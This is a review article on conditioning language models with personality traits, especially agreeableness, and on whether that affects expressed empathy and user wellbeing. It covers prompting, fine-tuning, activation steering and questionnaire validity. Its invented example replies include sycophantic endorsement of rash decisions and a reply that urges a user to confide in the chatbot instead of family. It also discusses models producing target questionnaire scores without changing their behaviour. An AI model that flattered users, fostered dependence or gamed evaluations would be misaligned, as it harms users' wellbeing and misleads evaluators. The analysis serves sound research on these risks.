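# Personality Conditioning of Language Models and Its Effects on Empathy and User Wellbeing

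## What personality, empathy and wellbeing mean in this research

Personality conditioning is any method of making a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, express a chosen personality trait. A developer can write the trait into the model's instructions, train the model further on examples of it, or alter the model's internal activity. Agreeableness, the trait that covers compassion, trust, cooperation and avoidance of conflict, is of particular interest because many people now bring personal troubles to chatbots. An agreeable model seems likely to treat them kindly, but researchers have to test whether it does and whether kind replies help users. Those tests rely on concepts from personality psychology, empathy research and the measurement of mental health.

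In an invented example, a user writes, "I froze in my presentation today and my manager had to finish it. Everyone saw. I think I should quit tomorrow." A model with no assigned personality answers, "One bad presentation rarely decides how a manager sees an employee. Wait a few days before making a decision, and ask your manager for feedback." When instructed to be highly agreeable, the same model answers, "I'm so sorry. That sounds humiliating, and it makes sense that you want to get away from it. You know your situation best, and if quitting feels right, I support you."

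Most readers would probably call the agreeable reply kinder because it names a feeling and connects it to what happened. It also drops the advice to wait. The instruction may not have caused the difference, since a model can answer the same message differently on a second try. Other open questions are whether the reply is more empathetic by a measure that could be applied to thousands of replies, whether this user would feel understood, and whether they would be better off that night or a month later.

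### Agreeableness and its parts

The Big Five is the standard model of human personality. It places a person on five continuous scales: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists divide each of these broad traits into narrower ones called facets. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) presents a public-domain questionnaire of 120 items. It uses four items to measure each of the six facets of agreeableness: trust, morality, altruism, cooperation, modesty and sympathy.

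The items for these facets measure very different things. Altruism includes "Love to help others" and "Am concerned about others", and sympathy includes feeling for people who are worse off. Agreeing with these statements describes something close to empathy. The cooperation items are "Love a good fight", "Yell at people", "Insult people" and "Get back at others", and respondents score high by denying them. A person who never quarrels and never notices anyone's feelings could therefore get the highest cooperation score. Of the 24 agreeableness items, 17 are scored this way. Commercial chatbots rarely yell at or insult anyone, so they would presumably score well on much of the agreeableness scale before any conditioning.

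Researchers have not agreed on a single list of facets for agreeableness. *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures* (2017) used items from 22 scales, completed by 1,205 people, and identified compassion, morality, trust, affability and modesty, with no separate facet for cooperation. A coarser division is more useful for research on chatbots. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016), in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, distinguish two aspects of agreeableness. Compassion is the tendency to feel concern for others. Politeness is the tendency to respect others, follow social norms and hold back aggression. The trait as a whole also includes a tendency to yield to others. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which agreeable people more often accepted unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where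 one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses.

The aspect of agreeableness that predicts helping seems to depend on the situation. In Zhao and colleagues' games, 560 participants allocated money to a partner, and politeness predicted how much they gave while compassion did not. Yarkoni, Ashar and Wager (2015), in *Interactions between donor Agreeableness and recipient characteristics in predicting charitable donation*, showed 284 people short biographies of individuals in need and let them donate up to a dollar. The facets related to compassion (trust, altruism and tender-mindedness) predicted donations somewhat better than those related to politeness, although the evidence was modest. A distressed user has more in common with the people in those biographies than with a partner in a money game. Yarkoni and colleagues also found that agreeable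 participants' extra generosity went mainly to recipients whom most people would judge deserving. Human agreeableness therefore leaves room for judgement, but it is an open question whether instructing a model to be "agreeable" produces similar judgement.

The agreeable reply in the example mixes the two aspects. "That sounds humiliating" expresses compassion, and "if quitting feels right, I support you" expresses deference. A researcher who assigns the label "highly agreeable" gets some of both, so empathy and deference may increase together.

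People's ratings of their own personality can also differ from how others see them. Johnson compared self-ratings with ratings by acquaintances in a community sample. The two correlated most weakly for agreeableness, at .31 to .38, compared with .49 to .58 for openness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If people's own accounts are such a weak guide to how agreeable others find them, a model's answers to the same questionnaire also need to be checked against its behaviour.

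### Kinds of empathy

Psychologists usually separate cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a common questionnaire, has a perspective-taking scale for cognitive empathy and an empathic-concern scale for affective empathy. One perspective-taking item is about trying to put yourself in the shoes of someone you are upset with. *Exploring Multivariate Profiles of Psychological Distress and Empathy* reproduces an empathic-concern item about feeling protective towards someone whom others take advantage of. That item arguably describes concern for a person more than a shared emotion, so even the human scales fit the definitions loosely.

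People who describe themselves as agreeable also tend to describe themselves as empathetic. *Similar Personality Patterns Are Associated with Empathy in Four Different Countries* (Melchers, Li and colleagues, 2016) surveyed about 900 people, mainly undergraduates, in China, Germany, Spain and the United States. Agreeableness correlated at .33 with perspective taking, at .35 with empathic concern and at .47 with the Empathy Quotient, which combines both kinds of empathy. A correlation of .35 means that agreeableness and empathic concern share about 12% of their variance, so they overlap but are far from identical. Earlier estimates cited in the paper range from a correlation of .75 with the Empathy Quotient in an American study to almost no relation in a Japanese one. *Associations between empathy and big five personality traits* found a correlation of .37 between agreeableness and perspective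 taking among Chinese medical students. The more agreeable students also reported less personal distress, which is the anxiety people feel themselves in tense situations.

In all these studies the same person fills in both questionnaires, so some of the overlap may come from a general habit of describing oneself favourably. Compassion probably also accounts for more of the overlap than politeness does. *Examining Psychedelic-Induced Changes in Social Functioning and Connectedness* pairs empathic concern with compassion on conceptual grounds, but notes that there is no specific empirical work on this pairing.

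A language model's replies cannot show whether it has affective empathy, because sharing a feeling requires having one. Researchers can test part of cognitive empathy by giving the model an account of an event and checking whether it names the emotion that the writer reported. They can also measure expressed empathy, which is the features of a reply that recognise and respond to another person's feelings. A trained rater or a scoring program can mark "That sounds humiliating" as expressed empathy from the text alone, even if nothing in the model resembles sympathy. Perceived empathy is how empathetic a reader or user judges the reply to be, so measuring it requires asking people.

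Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) uses "affective" for recognising the user's emotion and "cognitive" for writing a suitable reply, which nearly reverses the usual meaning of "affective". Its personas describe the user's age, gender and culture, whereas in work on personality conditioning a persona is normally the character the model plays.

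Users do not distinguish between the kinds of empathy either. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 instructed to show different levels of social qualities. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far the chatbot shared their feelings and how far it could take their perspective. In the half of the experiment that varied empathy, raising the instructed cognitive empathy from minimal to maximal increased the perspective ratings by 0.31 points, while raising affective empathy over the same range increased them by 0.46. A perceived-empathy score seems to reflect a general impression of the chatbot more than a judgement about one kind of empathy.

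### Warmth, sycophancy and relationship-seeking

Warmth is how strongly a text leads readers to infer friendly and well-meaning intent. It directly increases perceived empathy. In the other half of their experiment, Kadambi and colleagues varied warmth, and the warmest version scored 1.7 points higher than the least warm on sharing the user's feelings and 1.3 points higher on taking the user's perspective. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A relationship-seeking model presents itself as a social partner and tries to build a bond with the user.

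These often appear together, but each can occur largely without the others. Suppose the user from the example adds that they want no advice, only a draft of a resignation letter.

A model could answer, "Understood. No advice. Here is a draft for you to edit." This reply is agreeable in the cooperative sense, because the model does what the user asks and avoids an argument. The tone is flat, and the reply includes no claim that resigning is wise.

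A warm reply can still refuse a request and openly contradict the user, as in "I'm glad you wrote, and I can tell today hurt. I won't draft the letter tonight, because I think quitting now would be a mistake." Warmth overlaps with the compassionate part of agreeableness, so the two are not completely separate.

A sycophantic reply can be harsh. For example, "You're right and they're fools. Quit." flatters the user and endorses a rash plan, but it also insults the user's colleagues, which would lower its score on Johnson's cooperation facet.

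The reply "Don't take this to your sister. Bring it to me first, tomorrow at nine" contains no kind words, praise or concessions. It is still relationship-seeking, because it tells the user to give the model a role in their life that a relative would otherwise have.

An experiment that changes only the label "agreeable" may affect all four of these at once. If users then do better or worse, researchers cannot tell from the label alone which of the four caused the difference.

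### Mood, mental health and other people's personalities

Wellbeing similarly needs to be split into momentary mood and psychosocial health. Momentary mood is how good or bad a person feels just before or after a conversation, and researchers can record it with one or two rating questions. Psychosocial health is lasting wellbeing, which they track with longer-established scales.

| Scale | What people report | Period |
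|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | How much of the time they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life | Last two weeks |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they feel left out, isolated or short of companionship | No fixed period |
| PHQ items (Patient Health Questionnaire) | How often symptoms of depression troubled them, such as low mood or loss of interest | Last two weeks |
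| GAD items (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) | How often they felt nervous or could not stop worrying | Last two weeks |
| Lubben Social Network Scale | How many relatives and friends they hear from, can confide in and can call on for help | Contact at least monthly |

A ten-minute chat can hardly change someone's answer to a question about the last two weeks, so a single-session experiment can measure mood and very little else. Scores on different scales can also move in different directions. A user who talks to a chatbot every night might report less loneliness on the UCLA scale but fewer friends on the Lubben scale. In the opening example, the agreeable reply might improve the user's mood at midnight but leave them without a job by the end of the week.

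Studies of couples suggest that one person's personality is weakly associated with their partner's wellbeing. *Predicting relationship and life satisfaction from personality in nationally representative samples* (2010) used large samples of married couples in Australia, the United Kingdom and Germany. A person's own personality accounted for 10% to 15% of the variation in their life satisfaction. Their partner's personality accounted for 1% to 2%, and for 1% to 3% of the variation in relationship satisfaction. These partner effects were largest for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Similarity between partners explained little in that study. *Longitudinal Actor, Partner, and Similarity Effects of Personality on Well-Being* (2019), based on 4,464 couples, also found that similarity explained only a small amount, although women whose partners resembled them in agreeableness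 reported more support over the study's eight years.

The larger of these figures does not apply to chatbots. An agreeable person may be more satisfied because others treat them well in return, or because they get into fewer fights, but a user doesn't gain those benefits when a developer gives the trait to a model, since the user's own personality stays the same. The relevant human comparison is the partner effect, which is small and comes from correlations within marriages, where spouses also share money, housework and often children. Even this comparison is rough, because a developer can push a model's personality well past the range found among spouses. The share of variation explained by ordinary differences between spouses therefore does not limit the effect an extreme setting could have.

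### From label to wellbeing

The claim that an agreeable chatbot is good for people depends on three steps. First, labelling the model as agreeable has to change the replies people receive, not just the model's answers to a questionnaire. Second, users have to notice the difference and read it as empathy. Third, feeling understood has to improve their mood or, for a stronger claim, their psychosocial health.

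A change at one step in the chain may not lead to a change at the next, and some effects may skip steps. The user in the example might find both replies equally caring but still resign because one of them endorsed the idea. The label would then have affected the user's life without changing perceived empathy.

Evidence for each link in the chain does not establish the whole chain. If expressed empathy correlates at .5 with perceived empathy, and perceived empathy at .5 with later wellbeing, the correlation between expressed empathy and wellbeing can be anywhere from −.5 to 1. To test the whole chain, an experiment must assign the personality label at random and follow users long enough to measure their wellbeing. It must also measure the replies and users' impressions of them to find where an effect arises or disappears.

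## How a personality trait is given to a language model

Researchers can give a language model a personality trait by changing its prompt, its weights or its activations. The prompt is the text the model receives before it replies. The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed from one conversation to the next, while the activations are numbers the model computes afresh for each piece of text. With any of these methods, researchers have to define the trait they want, and the definition of "agreeable", for example, differs among published methods.

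### Describing the trait in the prompt

The simplest approach is to put a statement about personality before the model's task. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, tested this on BERT and GPT-2, two small early models. They took statements from a Big Five questionnaire, added adverbs ranging from "never" to "always", and gave the models one of these statements before having them answer the questionnaire. "I never have a soft heart" lowered GPT-2's agreeableness score, and no other statement changed that score as much. For a typical statement, scores closely followed the strength of the adverb, with a median correlation above .8 in both models. The mean correlations were only .40 and .54 because some statements shifted scores in the wrong direction. Caron and Srivastava suspect that the models process double negatives incorrectly.

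In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) turned this into a graded scale. They assembled 104 adjectives, starting from a list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. The words for high agreeableness are trustful, moral, honest, kind, generous, altruistic, cooperative, humble, sympathetic, unselfish and agreeable, and each has an opposite. Qualifiers give each pair nine levels. For example, level 1 is "extremely unkind", level 4 is "a bit unkind", level 5 is "neither unkind nor kind", level 7 is "kind" and level 9 is "extremely kind". The researchers combined all the adjectives at one level into a first-person description and instructed the model to match it.

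In eleven of the twelve models tested, questionnaire scores rose with the requested level, with an average rank correlation of at least .80. The size of the change depended on the model. Scores for Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, moved by an average of 3.67 points on a 1-to-5 scale between the lowest and highest settings, while scores for the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct moved by 0.78. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set that trait alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set every trait.

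Questionnaire scores have reliability problems, but Serapio-García and colleagues also had four models write social media posts. A program that estimates personality from text rated the posts' agreeableness, and its ratings correlated at .77 to .89 with the requested level. The adjectives in the prompt therefore affected writing as well as self-report. However, the prompt does not specify how much kinder "very kind" is than "kind", or what an extremely kind reply to an upset person contains.

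In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) replaced the qualifiers with numbers. Their method, Big5-Scaler, gives the model a definition of each trait, a description of how it shows in behaviour, and a value such as 70 out of 100. They raised the value in steps of ten and had three models fill in two questionnaires at each step. For agreeableness, the assigned value and the resulting score correlated at .86 or higher for every model and prompt version.

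A high correlation shows that scores rise with the assigned number, but not that a model assigned 70 also scores 70. Cho and Cheong found that the gap between assigned and measured scores was usually smallest on a coarse 10-point scale, so the difference between 70 and 73 out of 100 probably has little effect. When they tried to reproduce the scores of 17 graduate students, the average error was about 1.8, only slightly better than the error of about 2.0 for random scores.

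A bare trait label can even lower a model's score on the trait it names. When Cho and Cheong told Alpaca-7B, another small model, to be an agreeable person, its average agreeableness score was 3.11, compared with 3.56 with no personality prompt. A Big5-Scaler prompt that defined the trait and set it to the maximum raised the score to 4.03. Newer models may handle the label better, but an experimenter who relies on the one word "agreeable" needs to check that it makes the model more agreeable.

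A prose persona describes a character instead of a trait, so it can convey whom the character cares about, which an adjective or a number cannot. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain every answer. As the television mobster Tony Soprano, it disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" because family and friends matter to him, but added that he would not go out of his way for just anyone. However, a persona also introduces other characteristics, such as the accent and self-interest in Soprano's answer, so an experimenter who compares two such personas cannot attribute users' reactions to agreeableness alone.

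### Training the trait into the model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected examples. To make a model agreeable, a developer can have a person or another model rewrite the replies in ordinary conversations to be more agreeable, then train the model on the rewritten versions. Researchers have used this method to make models warmer and test whether they become less accurate.

When a model is trained on replies rewritten to show a trait, the rewriter's choices define that trait. Suppose two rewriters are making replies more agreeable, and one original reply advises an upset user to wait a few days before resigning. One rewriter adds a sympathetic sentence and keeps the advice. The other adds the same sentence but changes the advice to "you know best". A model trained on the second rewriter's replies learns to withhold advice as part of being agreeable, although both sets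 of replies have the same label. Each trained model also has a single fixed strength of the trait, unless the training examples include trait scores.

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) makes personality traits continuously adjustable. A developer enters a score from 0 to 100 for each Big Five trait. A small network, the encoder, converts the five scores into 64 vectors, which the language model processes as if they were words at the start of the prompt. In this stage of training, only the encoder learns, from about 46,000 replies. Roughly 30,000 of these come from dialogues in which a speaker was told to be high or low in one trait, and the rest are Reddit comments by people with known Big Five scores.

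The encoder also learns from questionnaires. If the target for agreeableness is 75, the matching answer on a five-point scale is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, so the training rewards a 4 for "Love to help others". For the reversed item "Insult people", it rewards 5 − 4 × 0.75 = 2. Every item for a trait gets its answer from the same number, so a developer cannot use this part of the training to set the trait's facets separately, such as high compassion with low trust.

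Conditioning the model on these vectors makes its dialogue less natural, which a second stage is meant to correct. The model writes five replies, and another language model acts as a judge, rating how natural each reply is and estimating the personality it shows. Each reply's score is its naturalness minus its distance from the target personality. Cho and colleagues then train a small set of added weights to favour the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one.

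The training questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory and Johnson's 120-item questionnaire, and the test questionnaires were the Ten-Item Personality Inventory and the BFI-2. If training and testing had used the same items, a model could have done well by memorising the right digit for each sentence. On the unseen questionnaires, target and measured scores correlated at .97 to .99, which makes plain memorisation unlikely. The test was not fully independent, however, because the BFI-2 extends the Big Five Inventory and all four questionnaires measure the same five traits.

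Dialogues provide a better check. Model judges read conversations between two agents and picked the one with more of a given trait. With Cho and colleagues' full method, the judges were right 75.3% of the time. Without the questionnaire training, their accuracy fell to 51.3%, about chance, so that training evidently changed how the model conversed.

### Steering the model's activations

At each of its layers, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activation. Steering adds another list of the same length:

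h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector (the direction associated with the trait), λ sets the strength, and h′ is the activation the model uses from then on. A negative λ pushes the model towards the opposite of the trait.

One common way to find v is by contrast. Researchers run the model on texts that show a lot of the trait and on texts that show little of it, average the activations for each group, and subtract the low average from the high one. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and that agreeable texts averaged (3, 2) and disagreeable ones (1, 1). Then v = (2, 1). If the model is about to reply with h = (1, 2), the two settings below give very different results:

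- With λ = 0.5, h′ = (1, 2) + (1, 0.5) = (2, 2.5).
- With λ = 3, h′ = (1, 2) + (6, 3) = (7, 5).

Multiplying each of a point's numbers by the matching number in v and adding the results gives the point's position on the trait. The disagreeable average is at 3, the agreeable average at 8, and the unsteered activation at 4. Steering at 0.5 moves the activation to 6.5, which is still between the two averages. Steering at 3 moves it to 19, far beyond anything in the example texts. This distance is a likely reason strong steering produces nonsense.

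The vector also contains every other systematic difference between the two sets of texts. If the agreeable texts contain more flattery, steering towards agreeableness also adds flattery.

Frising and Balcells used a regression instead of the two-group contrast because Big Five scores are continuous. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the descriptions of the 406 characters, recorded its activations on ten general questions, and found the direction at each layer that best predicted the characters' scores. These directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, especially in the middle and late layers.

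They were less dependable as a means of control. In one test, the model chose the five statements that fitted it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Its choices shifted from introverted to extraverted as the strength went from negative to positive. The output stayed coherent only up to a strength of 0.4 in either direction. This figure depends on the length of the vector, so it does not correspond to the λ in the example. Vectors taken from the last word-piece of the prompt did not steer the model reliably.

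Steering also failed when the prompt described an extraverted character, and the model chose extraverted statements at every steering strength. In open-ended tasks, such as answering a dissatisfied customer, Frising and Balcells saw little change when they read the replies. They had no numerical measure for these tasks and acknowledge that the effect may have been too subtle to notice. This result matters more for research on empathy than the choice of statements, because answering a dissatisfied customer is more like answering a distressed user. However, researchers have since used a steering vector in conversation to change how a chatbot treated participants in month-long trials.

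### Rebuilding agreeableness for chatbots

The methods so far borrow agreeableness from human psychology. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of the trait make sense for a conversational agent. The model began with seven dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, humour, honesty, artificiality and serviceability.

For agreeableness, Dregger and colleagues kept five facets that experts in an earlier study had rated as important for machines. Compassion means conveying empathy and concern for the user's wellbeing, and respect means treating the user considerately. A trusting system does not assume the user has bad intentions and does not seem malicious itself. Social sensitivity means responding appropriately to the social side of a conversation, and flexibility means adapting when the interaction changes.

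They then wrote 127 questionnaire items for the whole model, mostly about observable behaviour, and cut them to 90 after a review by four specialists in human-computer interaction. In three experiments, 395 participants rated a chatbot on these items. In the first, 172 people asked a chatbot for film recommendations. In the second, 88 watched a video of a chatbot handling a returned package. In the third, 135 had a chatbot help them judge whether emails were fraudulent.

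Factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike, partly supported the design. Compassion, respect, trust and positive energy formed one group in both the film and the email experiments, although the researchers had placed positive energy under extraversion. Social sensitivity belonged to the group only in the email experiment, and flexibility did not belong to it in either. The package experiment had too few participants for a stable result. The final 41-item questionnaire measures agreeableness through positive energy, compassion, respect and trust, and a 69-item version adds social sensitivity.

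Ratings on the agreeableness items were also reasonably consistent with each other, with an internal consistency of .87 in the film experiment and .79 in the email experiment, where the maximum is 1. Participants in the email experiment also rated the chatbot on a short version of a human Big Five questionnaire, and the internal consistency of its agreeableness items was only .42. Compassion alone also had low internal consistency in that experiment, at .52, perhaps because checking emails gives a chatbot few chances to show compassion.

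These experiments varied humour, service orientation and artificiality, but not agreeableness. They support using the questionnaire to record users' impressions, but they do not show that instructing a chatbot to be agreeable raises its score, or that a chatbot with a high score benefits users. Most participants were highly educated German speakers.

### One label, three kinds of reply

Suppose a developer writes, "You are a highly agreeable assistant," and a user asks for help writing a nice note to their brother. The user is giving him all their savings for a new café, and his last two businesses failed.

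The model could reply kindly: "You clearly want this to work for him. Losing all your savings would hurt you both, so could you start with a smaller amount?" It could comply: "Of course. Here's a note: 'So proud of you. Go and make it happen.'" Or it could flatter the user: "What a generous thing to do. You've always had a good instinct for people, and this proves it." All three replies fit the instruction, but only the kind one mentions the risk.

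Which reply counts as more agreeable depends on the definition. On the questionnaire by Dregger and colleagues, the kind reply would score well for showing understanding of the user's situation. The compliant one fits the trust facet, which includes the item "The system believes everything the user says." Flattery does not count as agreeableness, and an item about flattering users to force decisions on them belongs to a separate dimension, Machiavellianism. The two dimensions correlated at −.03 in the email experiment, so users' ratings of the chatbot's agreeableness barely predicted how manipulative they found it.

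The adjectives that Serapio-García and colleagues use for agreeableness include "honest", which should discourage flattery, but also "cooperative" and "trustful", which favour compliance. In the questionnaire behind Frising and Balcells's vectors, nine of the ten agreeableness items are about being interested in other people or caring for them, and none is about trusting them or giving way. A vector fitted to those scores should therefore mostly reflect kindness. Two experiments could both report the effects of "agreeableness" when one varied sympathy and the other obedience. To tell which was varied, readers need the exact prompt or training examples and some sample replies.

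### Precision, persistence and users' instructions

Cho and colleagues compared several methods on the same model, Llama-3-8B. People read conversations between two agents with different profiles, picked the agent that showed more of a trait, and rated how natural the conversation was. The last column gives the average distance between the target and the questionnaire score. Always answering with the midpoint would give a distance of 28.9.

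| Method | Correct picks by readers | Naturalness (0–100) | Questionnaire error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the prompt (Big5-Scaler) | 73.3% | 74.4 | 20.7 |
| Steering vector | 78.5% | 20.2 | 28.8 |
| Trained changes to weights (DPG) | 69.9% | 66.2 | 28.5 |
| Trained changes to activations (PsychAdapter) | 71.2% | 53.6 | 28.8 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 | 10.5 |

FATE-5 came closest to the requested numbers, but it was the only method with questionnaire training. In conversation, its advantage over a plain prompt was about five percentage points, which could easily be chance with fewer than a thousand ratings spread over five methods. The steering result is compatible with Frising and Balcells's. They kept the strength low enough for coherent text and saw little effect in open-ended replies, while Cho and colleagues' steering made the trait visible but ruined the conversation.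 The comparison is loose because Cho and colleagues used a much smaller model.

Middle settings are also difficult because they can come across as high ones. In the package experiment, Dregger and colleagues scripted chatbots for medium and high service orientation, and users rated the two about the same on most facets. In the film experiment, the model put a joke into nearly every reply once its prompt mentioned humour. A prompt for moderate agreeableness may similarly produce sympathy in every message, whether or not the user needs it.

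There is very little evidence on how long a conditioned personality persists in conversation. A prompt's influence may fade as the conversation grows, because the prompt makes up a smaller share of the text. Changed weights affect every reply, and a developer can reapply a steering vector at each turn. Cho and Cheong compared each agent's first nine utterances with its tenth. A measure of speaking style gave similarities of about .8 out of 1, and a simpler measure gave .999 for all three models. The simpler measure is not very informative because its scores were nearly perfect for every model. Cho and Cheong also did not report how similar an agent with a different personality would have looked. Ten utterances are far fewer than a regular user exchanges with a chatbot in a month.

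None of these experiments had a user tell the model to drop its trait. In the closest evidence, a written character description cancelled Frising and Balcells's steering. If a user's request is as effective as that description, "be blunt with me" would cancel steering toward agreeableness at any strength that keeps the text readable. Frising and Balcells consider prompted traits relatively easy for experienced users to change or get around, and expect trained traits to hold up better. That seems plausible for most traits, but agreeableness may be an exception, because a model trained to do whatever the user wants may readily stop being nice when asked.

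## What questionnaires show about assigned traits

Researchers usually check whether a model shows an assigned trait by giving it a personality questionnaire. This takes little effort and produces a score that they can compare across prompts and models. But the score is useful to someone who wants a kinder chatbot only if it helps predict the model's other behaviour.

### From answers to a score

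A researcher shows the model a statement and asks it to rate how well the statement describes the model, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Many researchers put each statement in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Some have the model write a digit, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared how likely the model was to produce each possible answer next and took the most likely one.

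Agreeing with "Insult people" indicates low agreeableness, so researchers score items like this in reverse. On a five-point scale, they subtract the answer to each reverse-keyed item from 6, then average the points for all items. The table shows how two invented models score on four items from Johnson's questionnaire.

| Item | Model A's answer | Model A's points | Model B's answer | Model B's points |
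|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love to help others | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Am concerned about others | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Insult people (reversed) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Get back at others (reversed) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | | 4.5 | | 3.0 |

Model A looks highly agreeable. Model B looks moderately agreeable, but it agreed with contradictory statements, so its 3.0 says little about kindness. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate a respondent's trait from this kind of response bias. If F is the average raw answer to the ordinary, forward-keyed items and R is the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones, then on a five-point scale:

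trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

For Model A, F is 4.5 and R is 1.5, which gives a trait estimate of 4.5 and a bias of 0. For Model B, F and R are both 4, which gives a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 1.

The bias cancels out of the ordinary score only if the scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Johnson's agreeableness scale has 7 forward-keyed items and 17 reverse-keyed ones. A model that answered 4 to every item would score 2.6, and one that answered 2 would score 3.4, so the second model would look more agreeable just because it disagreed with every item.

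### Reliability and validity

A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results. One common measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when respondents who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others.

Construct validity is the degree to which a questionnaire measures the trait it is meant to measure. If a questionnaire measures agreeableness, its scores should correlate strongly with other agreeableness tests (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of other traits (discriminant validity). They should also correlate with things that accompany agreeableness in people, such as low aggression (criterion validity).

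Predictive validity is the degree to which questionnaire scores predict what the respondent does outside the questionnaire. It matters most for chatbots, because a developer who makes a model agreeable wants to change how it treats users. The human standard is not very high. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's broad traits rarely correlate above about .20 with any specific behaviour.

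### The case for questionnaires

Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They needed each model's answers to vary, so they put short biographies before the items. One biography describes a person who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. Combining 50 biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale gave 1,250 versions of the test for each model.

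Base models, which are trained only to continue text, did badly. For PaLM 62B, a Google base model, alpha ranged from −.55 to .67, and matching traits on the two questionnaires correlated at only .05 on average. Flan-PaLM 62B, a version further trained to follow instructions, had reliability figures averaging in the mid to high .90s, and its scores on the two questionnaires correlated at .87. The correlation reached .90 for the larger Flan-PaLM 540B and for GPT-4o.

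In most of the instruction-trained models, as in people, higher agreeableness scores went with lower scores on an aggression questionnaire. The base versions of Llama 2 showed no adequate relationship between the two. Because aggression was also measured by questionnaire, a model could produce the expected correlation simply by recognising which statements sound nice.

Serapio-García and colleagues recognised this problem and compared questionnaire scores with the program's ratings of the models' social media posts. The two correlated at an average of .67 across the five traits, compared with .38 for people in earlier research. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes its method as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for popular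 chatbots.

The comparison with people makes the models look somewhat better than it should. Each model's questionnaire score and posts came from the same personality description, often an extreme one such as "extremely kind", so the description could have shaped the score and the posts separately. The posts were also status updates rather than replies to someone in distress, so they cannot show how an "extremely kind" model would respond to a distressed person.

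### Why scores can mislead

Models often answer the same question consistently but change their answers when the wording changes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing an item or reordering the options changed the results. Contreras also tested 25 models with direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies. Each model's answers to the direct statements were very stable over 30 repetitions, but how the models ranked on the statements was unrelated to how they ranked on the scenarios, with an average correlation of −.07. A researcher who only repeats a question can therefore mistake a stable response to one wording for a stable trait.

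Models have also probably seen the questionnaires in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires. The models identified the trait or value behind each item with an average accuracy score of .94 out of 1. When the researchers blanked out an item's key word, GPT-5 restored it 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39% for all the models. When told to answer so as to get a particular score, GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

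A model labeled "agreeable" could therefore score high by picking the answers that count as agreeable, without treating users any differently. The experiment does not show that models do this when nobody gives them a target, but a high score does not rule it out.

Response bias is another problem. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) measured it by subtracting the average points on reverse-keyed items from the average points on forward-keyed ones. Model B in the table would have a bias of 2 by this measure. The average for about a million people was close to zero, while GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had 1.5.

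Those models are now old, but Meyer and colleagues found response bias in 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and recent versions of Claude. Their test measures the correlation between respondents' average agreement with forward items and their average agreement with reverse items. If respondents differ mainly in agreeableness, those who agree more with "Love to help others" should agree less with "Insult people", and the correlation should be negative. For agreeableness, the correlation was −.69 among 20,993 people and +.61 among the models.

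Meyer and colleagues use the formula (1 + r) / 2 to convert a correlation r into the share of variation that comes from bias. For agreeableness, this gives about 16% in people and 81% in models. Some models leaned towards low numbers whatever the item, so the bias did not always favour agreement. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models, whose typical bias on agreeableness matched the median person's.

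These results are a strong reason not to rank models by their agreeableness scores. They matter less for an experiment that compares one model with and without a label, because Meyer and colleagues tested every model in its default state. Response bias is also unlikely to explain the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues found. Their 300-item questionnaire has roughly equal numbers of forward and reverse items, so a habit of agreeing would have made the scored items less consistent. An experimenter can check a labelled model by calculating its trait score and response bias separately. If the label raised agreeableness, the forward average should rise and the reverse average should fall.

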